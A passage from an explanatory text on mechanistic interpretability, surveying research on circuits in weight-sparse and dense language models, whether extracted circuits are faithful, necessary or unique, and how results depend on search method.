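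A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.04 over 50. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists. The full, unpruned model did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

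### Sufficient and necessary circuits

The search for a circuit tests whether its nodes are sufficient, because they must perform the task while every other node stays at its average. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed only the circuit's nodes, so the circuits were also necessary.

A circuit can be sufficient for a correct answer without being necessary. Suppose the model answers correctly whenever a total signal exceeds 0.5, and units A and B each contribute 1. Unit A is sufficient, but the model still answers correctly without it because B remains.

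At any given task loss, circuits in sparse models have roughly 16 times fewer connections than those in dense models. Counting connections favours sparse models, since any set of nodes in a sparse model has fewer connections between them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead in a replication on models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

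Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both problems as unsolved.

### When a circuit misrepresents the model

Drori also found that the search can produce circuits that the full model does not use. In one experiment, Drori searched for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name in sentences that should continue with "he" or "she". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task. The search had built a new computation from the model's parts. A necessity test would expose this circuit, because removing nodes cannot break a task that the full model does not perform.

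A subtler failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The two names always had opposite genders during the searches, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Of 100 searches with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits were almost always wrong when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts.

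Part of the problem is that transformers rescale their internal signals to a standard size. When a search removes most of the signals, this rescaling amplifies the rest, so a few nodes can replace many. Fixing the scale at its original value made Drori's circuits much larger, and they then generalised better in a larger model but worse in a smaller one. A commenter on the study suggested removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the result does not depend on removals whose side effects happen to cancel.

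The effect of removing a signal also depends on the value that replaces it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. These neurons were nearly constant across questions and acted much like a bias, so zeroing them showed that the model depends on them but not that they carry information about any particular city.

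### Testing individual weights

A circuit explains one task, but the same weight may contribute to many. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when each weight matters across all the text a model handles. Their procedure is automatic:

1. Set one weight to zero and measure how much the model's predictions change at each token, and how much its average error changes overall.
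2. Collect the places that account for 90% of the total change in predictions, with eight tokens of context on each side.
3. Ask a language model to write 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what these places have in common. A function returns true or false for any position in a text.
4. Restore the weight only where a function is true, and calculate how much of the damage this repairs. Then restore it only where the function is false.

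The first share is the *recovery*, and the second is the *inverse*. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse, and a weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75. Suppose removing a weight raises the error by 0.0010. If restoring it where the function is true leaves a rise of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A function that is true at a random 40% of positions would score only about 0.4. Functions that are true more than half the time do not count, because a function could otherwise score well just by being true at nearly every position.

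The researchers then tested each chosen function on new text. The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes only weights whose average score on ten further samples was reliably above the passing threshold.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
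| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, even the dense models seemed to have a fair number of describable weights, but nearly all of these failed the strictest test. Among weights with a large effect on the error, up to 20% to 30% passed on new text in the sparse models, compared with 0% to 3% in the dense ones. For example, one weight in OpenAI's model mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from".

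### Weights that failed and weights with little effect

Most high-effect weights failed even in the sparse models. Removing these weights changes the error, so they matter, and failure means only that the procedure found no adequate description. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when the functions could use only the current token, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. When the functions could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the weight scored 0.83. Other weights may depend on meaning or on text further back, which these functions cannot easily express. Changing the language model that writes the functions shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

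Passing also has a limited meaning, because a function describes when a weight matters but not what the weight then contributes to the computation.

Weights with tiny effects are harder to judge. If removing a weight changes the average error by less than about 0.000001, numerical noise dominates the measurement, and a function can score well or badly by chance. In one neuron of Drori's sparse model, 66 of the 86 surviving input weights had effects below the noise level, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not analyse them.

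Some of the 66 weights may still be relevant. A weight that raises the error by 1 at one token in two million has an average effect of 0.0000005, but a large effect at that token. Small effects can also add up, and weights can substitute for one another, as in earlier examples. Removing all 66 together would show whether they matter to the neuron as a group, and testing them on unusual text might reveal rare cases where individual weights matter.

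### Several explanations for one network

A circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for alternative circuits in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, had learned XOR, the two-switch light problem. The researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that solved the problem perfectly.

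They then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate. Suppose a unit returns 0 when both switches are down, 1 when one is up and 2 when both are up. The unit computes "at least one switch is up" if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and "both are up" if it is between 1 and 2. An interpretation of a circuit was valid if the gates assigned to all its units were consistent with one another. Each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

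Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two logical recipes for XOR and searching for units whose values matched each recipe's intermediate steps. To test a match, they replaced those values with ones from a different input and checked whether the output changed as expected from the recipe. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each recipe.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

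These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because they include every subnetwork that works, not only the smallest. Ten connections that make no difference would turn one circuit into 1,024. Choosing the smallest circuit, as Gao and colleagues try to do, removes these connections. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they see little reason to reject a quite different explanation just because it needs one more unit.

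Testing for necessity helps but does not guarantee a unique circuit. Suppose units A, B and C each contribute 1, and the model answers correctly if the total exceeds 1.5. Any two units are sufficient, and removing any two breaks the task. All three pairs therefore pass the tests for sufficiency and necessity. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter causal rules, under which an explanation would also have to include a reason for excluding each part left out. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it can be used to predict and control behaviour. The bracket-counting circuit meets that standard, since it was used to correctly predict a failure on long lists.

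Another reply is that tiny networks trained on a single task may be unrepresentative. The number of explanations did fall as the networks learned more tasks, at least up to four. But rival circuits also occur in language models. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that requires identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before reaching the answer, Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from the first-step question usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the cases where the full set changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no shared neurons could each change it in 3 of 10 for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Such rivals were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer.

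Separately trained networks can also differ. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 networks that all perfectly tracked whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. The smallest circuit had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

### Different circuits, same computation?

Circuits made of different connections may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common tokens for some searches and rare tokens for others. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with one group of tokens generally worked for the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most token groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers recommend repeating the search and keeping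 only the connections that most runs select.

They also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look better than they are. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, not only the connections that the search chose. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a high score obtained this way is weak evidence that the chosen connections are the right ones.

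In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reached a less reassuring conclusion with GPT-2 small, an older language model, on a single task. Mahale varied the search method, the way of removing components, the measure of success and other settings, all within published practice. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. The similarity in how the circuits functioned was 0.015, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the circuits were not arbitrary, since pairs of equal size led to different conclusions about how the model performs the task 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits.

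The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the text, while Mahale changed the method. Repeated runs of one method may recover the same computation by different routes, but another reasonable method may select a circuit that behaves differently. Agreement between runs therefore has the same weakness here as it did for the smelting cell.

Sparse training does not remove this dependence on method. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step in short logical proofs. The circuits of a dense model and a 75% sparse one seemed to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between equally ranked heads, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. The researchers got a clearer result from a more direct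 test, in which they removed from a sparse model the components that appeared in circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in those for the corresponding single rules. Accuracy fell on the multi-rule proofs but stayed largely intact on the single-rule proofs.
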